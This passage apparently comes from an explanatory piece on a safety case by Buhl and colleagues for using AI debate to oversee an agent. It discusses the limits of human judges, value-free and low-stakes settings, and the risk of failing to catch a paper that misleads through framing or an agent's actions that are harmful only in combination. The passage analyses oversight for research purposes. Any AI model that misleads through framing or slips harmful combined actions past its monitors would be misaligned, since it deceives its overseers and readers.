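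Buhl and colleagues assume that human judgement has a limited rate of systematic error on the questions that debates reach. People can't judge every training debate, so an AI system would imitate the human judges, and its errors in imitating them would have to be limited too. Developers could compare people's verdicts with known answers in a subject such as mathematics, but the results might not apply to questions without known answers. They could also test for known biases, but not for undiscovered ones. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

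They make the task easier by leaving out questions that involve value judgements and by choosing a setting where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Deciding whether to release a powerful system meets neither condition, because the overseer has to weigh risks against benefits and a single wrong approval could do great harm.

Even within those limits, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate could miss a misleading presentation. Before anyone uses a paper by the agent, debates would address questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. A paper with only true claims could pass and still mislead readers through its framing. Buhl and colleagues would also hold debates on the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper, but they say that catching errors that are harmless individually but harmful together may need other methods.
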